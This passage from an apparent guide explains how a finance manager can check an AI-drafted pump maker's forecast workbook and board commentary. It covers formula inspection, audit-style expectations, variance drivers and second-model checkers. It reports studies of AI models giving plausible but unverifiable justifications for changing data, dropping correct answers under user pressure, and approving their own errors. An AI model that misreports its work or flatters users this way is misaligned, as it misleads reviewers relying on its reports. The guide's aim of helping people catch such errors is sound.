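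ICAEW's item on debt is less obvious than the one on plugs. Many forecasts include a credit line that the company draws on when cash runs short and repays when it has enough. A faulty formula can keep "repaying" after the debt reaches zero, so the bank appears to owe the company money. The Financial Modeling Institute suggests comparing the credit line with the cash balance. Cash should be positive when the credit line is unused and near zero when the company is borrowing, unless the company must hold a minimum balance. The workbook should also show a warning if borrowing exceeds the bank's limit.

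### Inspect the workbook

A workbook that gives the right answers now can still give wrong ones next month, so the reviewer has to check the formulas and structure as well as the results. Excel can do much of the searching for errors. The methods below come mostly from the Financial Modeling Institute, whose guide suggests working backwards from the statements to the supporting calculations and then to the assumptions.

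| What to look for | How to find it in Excel |
|---|---|
| Typed values where formulas belong | Press F5, then choose Special and Constants |
| Numbers typed inside formulas | Press Ctrl and ~ to show all the formulas |
| Formulas that change across periods | Select the row and press Ctrl and \ |
| White text on a white background | Turn the background grey |
| Hidden sheets, rows and columns | Use the Unhide commands |
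| External links | Open Edit Links or Workbook Links |

The formula =B12\*1.08 contains a hard-coded growth rate of 8%. Some other typed numbers are harmless, such as the 12 in a formula that converts an annual fee to a monthly one.

Schnoor singles out formulas that change across a forecast as a frequent fault in AI-built models. These changes are hard to see because even correct formulas look different in each column. If volume is in row 3, price in row 4 and revenue in row 5, the revenue formula is =B3\*B4 in January and =C3\*C4 in February. Excel's R1C1 notation describes cells by their position relative to the formula, so the formula is =R[-2]C\*R[-1]C in both months. If March uses February's price by mistake, its formula is the only one that looks different. Cheng (2026), in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models*, uses this notation to group cells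 that do the same calculation.

An external link takes a value from another file. The directors may not have that file, and someone may change it after the review. ICAEW advises removing any link that the model doesn't need.

Overlong formulas make mistakes harder to find, even though they aren't necessarily wrong. Poeltl and colleagues found that on harder tasks, agents tended to pack the logic into long, nested formulas. Workbooks from the Excel add-ins also often lacked sources for their assumptions and notes explaining the formulas. The reviewer can ask the analyst to split a long formula into several labeled cells.

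This step misses formulas that are wrong in the same way every month, because no month stands out. It also misses omissions, such as a missing tax line. Errors may also enter a workbook after the review. Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company in which about 30% of the spreadsheets contained a formula that somebody had overwritten with a number. Locking the formula cells after the review prevents this.

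### Change an input

In the last step, the reviewer predicts the effect of changing one input, then makes the change in a copy of the workbook and compares the result with the prediction. Suppose the finance manager adds 1,000 pumps to next quarter's forecast volume, with price and unit cost unchanged at £475 and £310. Revenue should rise by £475,000, the cost of pumps by £310,000 and gross profit by £165,000. If revenue rises and the cost doesn't, a formula between the volume and the cost is broken. The prediction should come first because almost any movement can look right afterwards.

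Reviewers can enter extreme values to test the model's limits. If the factory can make at most 12,000 pumps a quarter, the finance manager might enter 15,000. If the workbook then reports revenue of £7.1m without a warning, it has no capacity limit, which is one of the faults on ICAEW's list.

The built-in checks need a test of their own. FM magazine's *Excel modelling* shows how to write one that compares net assets with equity:

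=(ROUND(C6-C10,5)<>0)\*1

The formula gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree. It rounds the difference to five decimal places so that tiny errors in the computer's arithmetic don't count as a difference. In a workbook in millions of pounds, that means rounding to the nearest £10.

The finance manager can test such a check by overtyping the stock figure with one that is £0.10m higher. This should unbalance the balance sheet and change the check from 0 to 1. If the check stays at 0 and other liabilities rise by £0.10m, the workbook contains a plug that adjusts itself. The test won't reveal a typed plug, like the £0.06m in the example, because its value doesn't change, so the reviewer still needs the reconciliation.

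ICAEW advises confirming that the checks work in every forecast period, since some cover only the first year. Reviewers can also type =1/0 into one of the checks to see whether the summary flag shows the error, because flags in AI-built workbooks sometimes show "OK" when a check is broken. These tests establish whether the parts of the model are connected properly, but not whether an assumption such as 8% volume growth is correct.

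### What checking software finds

Inspecting a large model by hand is slow. ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 12* describes a big model with 3,000 different formulas, in which someone who got 95% of them right first time would leave 150 mistakes. Banks often request a formal model audit before they lend based on such a model. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, report that the average commercial inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each. Having software flag the suspicious cells would take much less time.

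Aurigemma and Panko tested how well human inspection and checking software find natural errors, which people had made by accident. They used 44 spreadsheets in which business students had projected a company's income for two years. The spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Another 44 students each inspected one spreadsheet without knowing whether it had any errors, and together they found 54 of the 97 (56%). Five more students then ran two checking tools, Excel's own Error Check and a product called Spreadsheet Professional. These students knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether the software had usefully flagged them. They recorded five useful flags in 970 opportunities (97 errors, five students and two tools).

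The likely reason is that 84% of the errors were in the plan. The student had misunderstood what to calculate, then entered the wrong formula without making any further mistakes. A program that searches for irregularities would treat such a formula as normal. People found 48% of these errors because they could compare the spreadsheet with the description of the company.

Other studies found the software much more useful. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2001 test by Nixon and O'Hara in which the best tool scored 84% on 17 seeded errors. In Anderson's 2004 study, tools caught 82% of the numbers stored as text, which people mostly missed, but none of the mistyped data, which people caught 32% of the time. In a study of 50 real business spreadsheets by Powell, Baker and Lawson, automated tools found about 80% of the errors the researchers found. But nobody knows how many errors both the tools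 and the researchers missed, and the researchers spent only about three and a quarter hours on each file.

The 2010 result is therefore probably too pessimistic for business use. Students built the spreadsheets, and the test left out the tools' maps of how cells depend on one another. AI-built workbooks also contain many of the faults that such software is good at finding, such as typed values in a row of formulas, so it makes sense to run the software before the manual inspection. But the best agents' errors come mostly from misreading and poor judgement, which resemble the students' planning errors, so a report without flags is weak evidence that a workbook is correct.

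Newer tests mostly use language models instead of checking software, and the results vary widely with the task. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a small spreadsheet with 12 seeded errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while weaker models missed obviously odd numbers and profit formulas that left out fixed costs. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used 100 much larger workbooks, with 21 sheets on average, and asked the models to find and repair the errors. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fully repaired 12% of the workbooks. A single wrong cell anywhere in a workbook counted as a failure, though, and the model corrected about half of the cells that needed changing.

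The most favourable result comes from outside finance. In *Automated Quality Control of Health Economic Excel Models*, an AI agent reviewed four models used to assess medical treatments and raised every major and moderate issue that human reviewers had raised, as well as some they had missed. Because the agent was scored against the human reviews, an error that both the agent and the reviewers missed would not have lowered its score.

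### Why the AI's own answer does not settle the matter

Asking the AI whether it made a mistake is not a reliable substitute for these checks. When Schnoor asked an AI whether a financial model contained links to other files, it gave the wrong answer and admitted the error once he pointed out the links. Under ICAEW's checklist, reviewers may ask the AI about links and hidden sheets but should confirm the answer by hand.

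An AI's explanation of a known error may also be unreliable. When Grossman and Hsu asked Claude why it had changed a data value, it replied that the new value made the optimisation more numerically stable. Grossman, an optimisation expert, didn't believe this, but he and Hsu couldn't disprove it without a long investigation. They point out that someone without that expertise might have accepted the explanation and thought they had learned something.

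Language models also seem worse at noticing their own errors than errors from other sources. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected errors in their own output and errors from outside. Its measure of the gap averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Cheng adds that a model given a spreadsheet as plain text can lose track of rows and columns, so it may misreport what a cell contains. He sells software that addresses this, but the problem could affect any AI that answers questions about its own workbook.

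Challenging the AI's answers has mixed effects. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With enough space to reason, one model corrected 43% of its wrong answers but abandoned 14% of its right ones. Because it had started with 66% right, the challenge raised its score by nearly six points overall.

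At the same rates, challenging every figure would make a mostly correct draft worse. Suppose 95 of 100 figures are correct and the finance manager challenges them all. The AI would correct about two of the five wrong figures and spoil about 13 of the right ones. On an easier set of questions, the model gave up only 3.6% of its right answers, but even at that rate it would spoil about three figures and correct two or three. Larger models may do better, but a reviewer who sees the AI change its answer still can't tell whether it
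 has corrected an error or introduced one.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested short factual questions and found even less benefit from expressing doubt. One model had 81 wrong answers that it had already repeated once. Asking several more times corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%. But the models also often switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the user stated the wrong one, so their agreement shows little about who is right. The models in Lee's study may have recovered more often because they could work out some of the answers by reasoning, whereas a forgotten fact has to come from another source.

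For the distribution cost, asking "Are you sure about the £0.45m?" gives the AI nothing new to work with. It is better to ask "Which ledger account and column did you take the £0.45m from?", because the finance manager can then open the ledger and check the column heading. ICAEW also suggests giving the AI the same request again in slightly different words and comparing the results. Any difference shows the reviewer where to look, but matching results don't prove the figure is right, because the AI may have wrongly used the year-to-date column both times.

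### What a clean result leaves unproved

A draft can pass all six steps and still contain an error that the reviewer overlooked. This is likely in a large workbook, because even people who looked at every formula in the experiments described earlier missed many of the errors.

A workbook can also correctly calculate something other than what was requested. Poeltl and colleagues asked agents to value a company on 20 July 2027. In that workbook, NPV, Excel's standard function for this purpose, would have given the value on 31 December 2026, 201 days too early. If an agent had used NPV without adjusting for the date, its workbook would still have had live formulas, statements that agreed and a result that responded properly to every input. A reviewer would have found the mistake only by rereading the request and comparing the dates.

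The pump maker's finance manager has corrected the distribution costs to £0.15m and the forecast cash to £0.46m. The commentary still attributes the quarter's revenue to strong demand and firm pricing, and the forecast still assumes that volume will grow by 8%. The ledger records sales of 10,800 pumps at an average of £475, but not why customers bought them or whether they will buy more.

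## Checking the explanation against the business

The pump maker's finance manager now has figures that agree with the ledger, but hasn't yet tested the reasons the draft gives for them. External auditors use analytical procedures for a similar problem. They estimate a figure from what they know about the business, compare it with the recorded figure and investigate any large difference. For example, an auditor who knows how many people a company employs and what it pays them can estimate the payroll without looking at any payslips.

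The international auditing standard for this method is ISA 520. The UK Financial Reporting Council's version, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), requires auditors to use reliable data, form an expectation precise enough to reveal a material error, and decide how large a difference from that expectation they will accept. If the difference is larger, they must ask managers about it and obtain evidence for the answer. The version from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, has the same requirements.

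A finance manager who reviews a board report can follow much the same steps, although ISA 520 doesn't apply to that review. Auditors use the method mainly to find wrong figures, whereas the finance manager has already checked the figures and wants to know whether the explanation is right.

### Write down an expectation before reading the draft

The reviewer should first write down what results they expect and why. They need to do this before the figure checks described in the previous section, because those checks require opening the draft.

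The best evidence for this step comes from *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance of Analytical Procedures?* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013). In the study, 59 auditors with an average of four years' experience worked on a case based on a real audit. The company reported gross profit of $20.0m, which was $1m too high because managers had not updated the standard costs they used to value production. All the auditors estimated gross profit from three years of earlier accounts, but 31 could also see the current year's figures. Afterwards, everyone saw the current figures, five possible causes of the increase and the result of an audit test for each cause.

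Only 13% of the auditors who had seen the figures first chose the right cause, compared with 54% of the others. Random guessing would have given 20%. The first group tended to favour innocent causes, such as cheaper raw materials. Six of them identified the most relevant test result, but only two of those six chose the right cause, compared with 14 of the 16 who identified it in the other group.

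The auditors who hadn't seen the figures gave an average estimate of $18.1m, compared with $19.7m for the other group. The correct figure was about $19.0m, so their estimates were no more accurate on average. They probably helped because they were far enough below the reported $20.0m to make that figure look suspicious.

This was one experiment with auditors from one firm, who reviewed a company's accounts rather than AI commentary. A finance manager who starts by reading the draft sees an explanation as well as a figure. That could influence them even more, but Pike and colleagues didn't test it.

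Suppose the pump maker's finance manager writes an expectation in the last week of September. The budget is for 10,000 pumps at a price of £500 and a cost of £300. A July price list gives distributors 5% off every model, so the price should be £475. The purchasing department has reported that materials, which make up £200 of each pump's cost, are now 3% more expensive, so the cost should be £306. The finance manager has no better estimate of volume than the budget, so the expected gross profit is

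10,000 × (£475 − £306) = £1.69m.

The finance manager would already know that "firm pricing" was doubtful on first reading the draft.

An expectation is useful only if it isn't based on the figure it will test. *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, a 2024 proposal from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, would forbid auditors to base their expectation on the company's own amount, a practice it calls "circular auditing". Asking the AI that wrote the commentary what gross profit should have been would also be circular. A finance manager who watches sales every week will already know roughly how the quarter went, but can still write down the reasons before the AI suggests any.

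### Set the gap that needs explaining

The reviewer also decides in advance how big a difference deserves an investigation. *Analytical procedures*, from the accountancy body ACCA, explains that auditors who calculate the differences first may let them influence both the expectation and the threshold. If the finance manager sees a difference of £92,000 and then sets the threshold at £100,000, no one will investigate it.

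Auditing standards may soon be stricter about this. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed revisions to ISA 520 and two related standards, with comments due by 15 December. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the proposals would cap the threshold at performance materiality, which auditors set below materiality so that several small errors don't add up to a material one. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the end of 2027 for the final standards.

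The pump maker's finance manager sets the threshold at £50,000. Actual gross profit was £1.782m, which was £218,000 below the budget but £92,000 above the expectation. The draft offers an explanation for the low profit, but the finance manager has more reason to ask why profit was so high, given the discount and the more expensive materials.

The guidance in ISA 520 says auditors should consider whether a budget shows the results managers expect or the results they hope for. The pump maker's directors will still want to know why the company missed its budget, so the commentary has to explain that gap too. But comparing the results with the expectation shows the finance manager which parts of the business they don't yet understand.

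A single total can also hide differences that partly cancel out. The company sold 800 more pumps than the finance manager expected, which added 800 × (£475 − £306) = £135,200. Each pump cost £4 more than expected, which subtracted £43,200 and left the difference of £92,000. With a threshold of £100,000, the total would have passed, even though the extra volume alone added more than that. It is therefore better to set separate expectations for volume, price and unit cost.

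Reviewers may not notice this weakness when the total happens to match. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* reports experiments on whether auditors trust an imprecise test too much because it gave a favourable result. In the finance manager's case, if actual gross profit matched expected gross profit, that would be weak evidence that either the price or the cost was as expected.

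### Split the variance into drivers

The next step is to calculate how much of the gap to budget came from volume, price and cost, usually by changing one at a time. The volume effect on revenue is the extra pumps multiplied by the budgeted price, or 800 × £500 = £0.400m. The price effect is the change in price multiplied by the pumps actually sold, or −£25 × 10,800 = −£0.270m. For gross profit, each extra pump adds its budgeted profit of £200, and the rise in unit cost also contributes to the gap.

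| Driver | Calculation for gross profit | Effect on revenue | Effect on gross profit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Volume | 800 × £200 | +£0.400m | +£0.160m |
| Price | −£25 × 10,800 | −£0.270m | −£0.270m |
| Unit cost | −£10 × 10,800 | None | −£0.108m |
| **Total** | | **+£0.130m** | **−£0.218m** |

Lower prices took £0.27m off revenue, so pricing was not firm. They reduced gross profit by two and a half times as much as the whole rise in unit cost did, but the draft attributes the fall in gross profit to material inflation.

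The split between volume, price and cost depends partly on a convention. The company sold 800 extra pumps at £25 below budget, and the £20,000 shortfall could count as either a volume effect or a price effect. If the finance manager values the extra pumps at the actual price and cost, volume adds £0.132m to gross profit, while price reduces it by £0.250m and cost by £0.100m. The total is the same and price is still the biggest driver. If the order did change with the convention, the commentary shouldn't include a ranking.

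An average price can also fall without any price cut, if cheaper products make up more of the sales. Suppose the company sells one pump for £600 and another for £400, and budgets to sell equal numbers of each, for an average price of £500. If the cheaper pump makes up 62.5% of the pumps sold, the average falls to £475. The finance manager therefore has to repeat the calculation for each model. Here the invoices show that every model sold for 5% less, so the discount was the cause.

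This calculation measures the drivers but not their causes. Rosemary Linden, president of Momentum CFO, told AFP that an AI-powered FP&A platform she tested identified the budget variances accurately but failed to explain the business reasons behind them.

### Seek operational evidence for each cause

For each cause the draft gives, the reviewer looks for a record of the activity itself, such as deliveries, hours worked or suppliers' prices. The sales ledger can't show whether demand was strong, because it records a sale the same way whether the customer needs the goods now or stores them in a warehouse.

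The pump maker sells only through distributors, so the finance manager asks them how many pumps they resold. *Analytical Procedures*, from the Kenyan accountancy institute ICPAK, describes a similar calculation that auditors often do with a company's own stock, in which opening stock plus production less sales should equal closing stock. For the distributors, purchases take the place of production. They bought 10,800 pumps and resold 9,900, so they hold 900 more than they did in July. The people who use the pumps bought 100 fewer than the 10,000 in the budget.

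A cause also has to be big enough to account for the result. In *When Judgment Counts*, an article for auditors that draws on earlier research, Bell and Wright (1997) point out that many auditors who choose a wrong explanation could easily rule it out by checking whether it accounts for the differences they found. A 3% rise on £200 of materials is £6 a pump, or £64,800 in total. That is 60% of the rise in unit cost and less than a third of the fall in gross profit. Payroll records show that overtime added the other £4 a pump. The draft's "material inflation" is real, but it isn't the main reason profit fell.

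| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand | Distributors' sales and stock | They resold only 9,900 pumps |
| Firm pricing | Invoices for each model | Every model sold for 5% less |
| Material inflation cut the margin | Suppliers' invoices and payroll | Materials explain £0.065m of the £0.218m |
| Sales of 11,664 pumps next quarter | Plant capacity and stock | The plant can make only 11,000 |

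The head of production says the plant can make 11,000 pumps a quarter, but the finance manager had assumed 12,000 when testing the workbook. The company could still meet the forecast by selling some pumps from stock. However, selling 664 more pumps than it makes would reduce stock by about £0.21m, and the draft's balance sheet shows stock rising by £0.10m. Bell and Wright recommend looking at such patterns across several accounts, because auditors who examine one account at a time can miss the cause.

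### State a rival cause and what would tell the two apart

A reviewer who starts with the AI's explanation tends to look for evidence that supports it. *The effects of counterexplanation and source of hypothesis on developing audit judgment* (Chung and Monroe, 1999) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors may do this when they inherit an explanation from a superior and have to justify their decision.

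One remedy is to write down why the explanation might be wrong, which researchers call counter-explanation. Koonce tested this in her 1990 dissertation, *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, with auditors investigating an unusual change in a company's gross margin. Auditors who explained in writing how an innocent cause could have produced the change became more confident in that cause, while those who wrote a counter-explanation became less confident in it.

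When auditors wrote both an explanation and a counter-explanation, whichever they wrote second seemed to have more influence. Koonce had predicted the opposite and called for other studies to repeat the result. She also found that auditors had more difficulty when they began with the counter-explanation. The evidence therefore favours having reviewers argue for the draft's explanation first, then against it.

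Reviewers seem unlikely to check an explanation against the business without a prompt. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk of Type II Errors*, cites several studies, including Koonce's 1992 article, in which auditors rarely wrote counter-explanations or considered other causes unless told to. He tested 78 audit seniors and managers on a file about a bank. The file's calculations were correct, but its preparer had accepted an innocent explanation for a fall in an important ratio without ruling out an error in the accounts.

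Reviewers who received a page of guidance on evaluating such explanations were less inclined to accept the file's conclusion. Reviewers whom Ballou asked to write review notes were more inclined to accept it, perhaps because the writing took up their attention. Few of the notes gave a reason why the explanation might be wrong. An empty box for "reviewer's comments" on a form may therefore do little good, and could even do harm. It would be better for the form to ask for another possible cause and the evidence that would distinguish it from the one given.

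Listing one or two other causes may not be enough. In a 1990 study by Heiman that Ballou describes, many auditors could think of no more than two alternatives to a client's explanation and then considered that explanation more likely than before. They may have taken the short list as a sign that there was little else to consider.

The finance manager also needs to compare their own explanation with an alternative. The distributors may have stocked up while the price was low, or they may have decided to hold more pumps permanently to deliver faster. Both would explain the 900 extra pumps, but they lead to different forecasts.

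| | Stocking up at the low price | Keeping more stock permanently |
|---|---|---|
| When the extra orders came | Shortly before the discount ended | When the distributors changed their policy |
| Distributors' stock next quarter | Falls by about 900 pumps | Stays at the new level |
| Pump maker's sales next quarter, if end demand holds | 9,000 | 9,900 |

The order book shows that most of the extra orders came in the last two weeks of September. The July price list gives no end date for the discount, so the finance manager has to ask about it.

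### Ask the people who run the operation

The reviewer should think of some possible causes before asking the operating managers. Bell and Wright warn that a plausible but wrong answer can stop auditors from considering others, especially when time is short. The reviewer's questions should also call for an explanation. The head of sales can easily say yes if the finance manager asks whether demand was strong, but has to give a reason if asked why so many orders arrived in the last two weeks of September.

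The head of sales replies that the discount was a promotion that ended on 30 September, and that he had phoned the distributors early in the month to warn them. That explains the timing of the orders. But he is responsible for the sales figures, so the finance manager shouldn't rely on his answer alone. The *Statement in Support of Proposed AS 2305* from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, takes the same view of auditors who rely only on inquiry. The finance manager calls the two largest distributors, and both confirm that they bought early and plan to order less in October.

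The draft's forecast contains a mistake like one AFP members reported in 2026. A senior finance professional described an AI recommendation based on incomplete context about a one-time pricing effect, and called it "not a math mistake, but a logic mistake". The remedy was to make the AI's assumptions visible and check its results against trusted data. In the pump maker's workbook, the list of assumptions would show a price of £475 for next quarter, and the finance manager could ask whether that price will last.

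If end demand stays at 9,900 pumps and the distributors sell the extra 900 from their own stock, the pump maker will sell 9,900 − 900 = 9,000 pumps, 23% fewer than the draft's 11,664. The next table shows the effect on gross profit, with the cost of a pump unchanged at £310.

| Forecast for next quarter | Pumps | Price | Gross profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Draft: 8% growth at the discounted price | 11,664 | £475 | £1.925m |
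| Distributors run down the extra stock, discount continues | 9,000 | £475 | £1.485m |
| Distributors run down the extra stock, discount ends | 9,000 | £500 | £1.710m |
| Distributors keep the extra stock, discount ends | 9,900 | £500 | £1.881m |

The draft forecasts too many pumps at too low a price. These errors partly cancel out in gross profit, but not when the directors use the forecast to decide how many pumps to make. If they run the plant at its limit of 11,000 and sell 9,000, the company will have 2,000 unsold pumps that cost £0.62m to make, which is more than the £0.60m in cash it had at the start of the quarter.

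The figure of 9,000 is still uncertain because end demand may fall when the price goes back up, and the distributors may take two quarters to use up their extra stock. The finance manager can give the directors a main forecast of 9,000 and an alternative of 9,900 if the distributors keep the stock, then check October's orders before the company commits to a production plan.

### List what should be there and is not

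The last step is to look for what the draft leaves out by checking it against a list, which must come from outside the draft. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* argues that testing more items within an accounting estimation process can't reveal what that process has left out.

It helps to write the list along with the expectation, before the draft can influence it. Useful sources include last quarter's commentary, the directors' recent questions, the loan agreement and a calendar of unusual events. For the pump maker's board report, the list might be:

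- the main drivers of the gap to budget, with amounts
- any change in prices, and when it ends
- distributors' stock
- plant capacity
- how quickly customers pay
- the minimum cash balance that the bank requires

The original draft covers only part of the first item. The list also leads the finance manager to notice that the forecast has sales growing by 8% but the amount owed by customers growing by 15%, from £2.10m to £2.42m. Nobody had questioned this. It implies that customers will take longer to pay, or that more of the sales will come late in the quarter, and the commentary mentions neither. In *AI can produce the answer. It can't own the decision*, Gurfinkel warns that a healthy cash forecast can hide a trend towards later payment even when no single customer's account looks alarming.

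After these checks, the commentary might read:

> Revenue was £5.13m, 2.6% ahead of budget. Distributors bought 10,800 pumps but resold only 9,900, and two of the largest told us they had stocked up before our 5% discount ended on 30 September. Gross profit was £0.218m below budget. The discount reduced it by £0.270m and higher unit costs by £0.108m, while the extra volume added £0.160m. We expect to sell about 9,000 pumps next quarter if end demand holds and distributors use up their extra stock.

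The directors no longer have a reason to raise production. They can also see that the discount moved some sales forward from the next quarter, which they should know before they approve another discount.

### How much supplying context helps

Some of the draft's errors arose because the AI lacked facts that the company had. If an analyst had uploaded the July price list with the results, the draft might not have included "firm pricing". The results from Argo-Bench and the students' activity records, described earlier, also suggest that added context usually helps.

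But context can only help if somebody has recorded it and thinks to include it. The facts missing from the pump maker's draft were in several places:

| Missing fact | Where it was | Could the analyst have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% discount | July price list | Yes |
| The 3% rise in material prices | Purchasing department's report | Yes |
| The plant's limit of 11,000 | The head of production knew it | Yes, after asking |
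| The end of the discount | Phone calls to distributors | Only if somebody wrote it down |
| Distributors' sales and stock | Distributors' own records | Only after asking them |

A finance team can write down more of these facts by keeping a log of unusual events, with the amount, the start and end dates, and the name of someone who knows the details. The AI can then read the log before it drafts the commentary. Standard instructions also help. Raymond Cheung, a vice president of corporate finance, told AFP that his team standardised its queries and data sources because its forecasts were inconsistent.

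Some context will probably never reach the log. TechRadar's *Why human judgement still matters in AI-powered finance*, by Spendesk's product chief, gives the example of a jump in supplier costs that looks like a contract problem but results from a strategy agreed in a leadership meeting. The people at the meeting may keep the decision confidential, or may not realise that it will affect the variance report. Gurfinkel describes a model that attributes falling profits to seasonal costs, when a sales manager knows that staff have been discounting more heavily to close deals. Both writers work for companies that sell finance software, and neither measures how often this happens.

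Recorded context also goes out of date. If nobody enters the end date of the discount, the AI may still use it to explain next quarter's prices. Context that is accurate but incomplete can also lead to a wrong explanation. If the analyst uploads only the purchasing report, the AI may wrongly blame material inflation and cite the report as evidence.

The reviewer should keep their own expectation out of the AI's context. If the finance manager tells the AI to expect gross profit of £1.69m because of a discount and more expensive materials, the draft will probably repeat those reasons. Their agreement would then be no evidence that either the manager or the AI is right. The AI can have the price list and the purchasing report, but the finance manager's conclusions from them should stay in a separate file until the draft is finished.

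## Using a second AI model as a checker

A second AI model can check a draft before the finance manager opens it. If it finds the wrong columns and incorrect sums, the manager has more time to call the distributors. How much it finds depends on which model is used and what information it is given. The table shows four arrangements, applied to the pump maker's original draft.

| Checker | What it could find | Main weakness |
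|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the draft | "Firm pricing", because the results show a lower average price | It may repeat the misunderstanding behind an error |
| A different model | The same contradiction, and some errors that the first model overlooks | Both models overlook some of the same errors |
| Several models, with their flags pooled | Most of what any of them finds | Somebody has to sort through all their false alarms |
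| A model that can open the ledger | Distribution costs for nine months instead of three | It has to look up the right line |

None of them could discover that distributors had stocked up before the discount ended, because nobody had recorded it.

### The same model or a different one

A model that misread "revenue" as orders when writing a draft may well misread it again when checking the draft. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this tendency with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, each in a new conversation and without knowing which model had answered. The odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

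A model may miss its own errors because it still lacks a fact it lacked while answering. More rounds of self-checking don't supply that fact, and in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) they replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than they fixed errors. This explanation is simpler than favouritism, which may not be the cause. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no bias towards a model's own text when the task was to revise it to meet verifiable instructions.

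*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared how well reviewers found 150 errors planted in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a new conversation, found 42.7% of the errors between them. When a model from another developer did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7%. But this was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus 4.6.

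Song planted the errors, so Opus 4.6 wasn't checking its own mistakes. A different model might have a larger advantage on the errors that Opus 4.6 makes naturally.

### Pooling several models

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, some by altering a sentence and others by deleting one. He compared eleven systems: nine versions or settings of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and two commercial tools for reviewing research. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71 of the 100, and Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, caught the fewest, 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model again found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

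All seven errors that escaped every system were omissions. In one, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would have asked whether they had left any out.

The eleven systems often missed the same errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. A company that pairs the two strongest models may therefore catch fewer additional errors than it expects.

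Pooling also works only if someone checks every flag, because a majority vote would discard a flag raised by just one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

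Averaging forecasts runs into the same difficulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two estimates by the same model. If *n* estimates have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Thirty estimates by one model are therefore worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1/0.591 = 1.7. These were small models, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. If three models all predict that the pump maker's volume will grow by 8%, their agreement adds little.

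Using a different checking method may help more than adding another similar model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks reasoning step by step with two AI judges that read each solution as a whole. At least one of these three checkers failed on 15 problems, but all three failed on only two.

### False alarms in financial statements

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems together made 3,641. Many of these must be duplicates, and some may describe real faults in the original papers. But at two minutes per comment, a person would need about 12 hours to sort through all eleven systems' comments on one paper.

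The detection rates may not carry over to finance either. Nobody knows whether the planted errors resemble those in an AI-drafted variance report. The systems also saw only the papers, so the test didn't cover errors that only a ledger or a lease would reveal. Omissions are probably hard to detect in finance too, because a missing loan repayment leaves nothing on the page for a model to question.

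*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested directly for false alarms, using the accounts of 43 large US companies. Fourteen models each judged 105 sets of financial statements, 43 of them unaltered and 62 in which Panda had changed one figure. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the unaltered sets. Two of those nine, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every unaltered set, so their flags would not help a reviewer tell which statements contained an error.

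The arithmetic behind the false alarms was usually right. Panda's statements listed only some of each company's accounts, and the models treated the missing lines as mistakes. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2bn. It reported an error because total current assets were $35.0bn, but the other $16.8bn was in assets that the statement didn't list. The instructions may have encouraged this by giving the models simplified sums to check.

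Claude Sonnet 4 found every error and raised no false alarms. But some altered figures were easy to spot, such as $534.66m in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4 found 79% of the errors. The newer Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged every unaltered statement, so a finance team should retest its checker whenever the model changes.

Raising no false alarms on 43 correct statements is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 8.2%. If 10 of 100 reports contain an error, a checker that finds 79% of them would flag about eight wrong reports. At a false-alarm rate of 8.2%, it would also flag about seven of the 90 correct reports, so nearly half its flags would be false.

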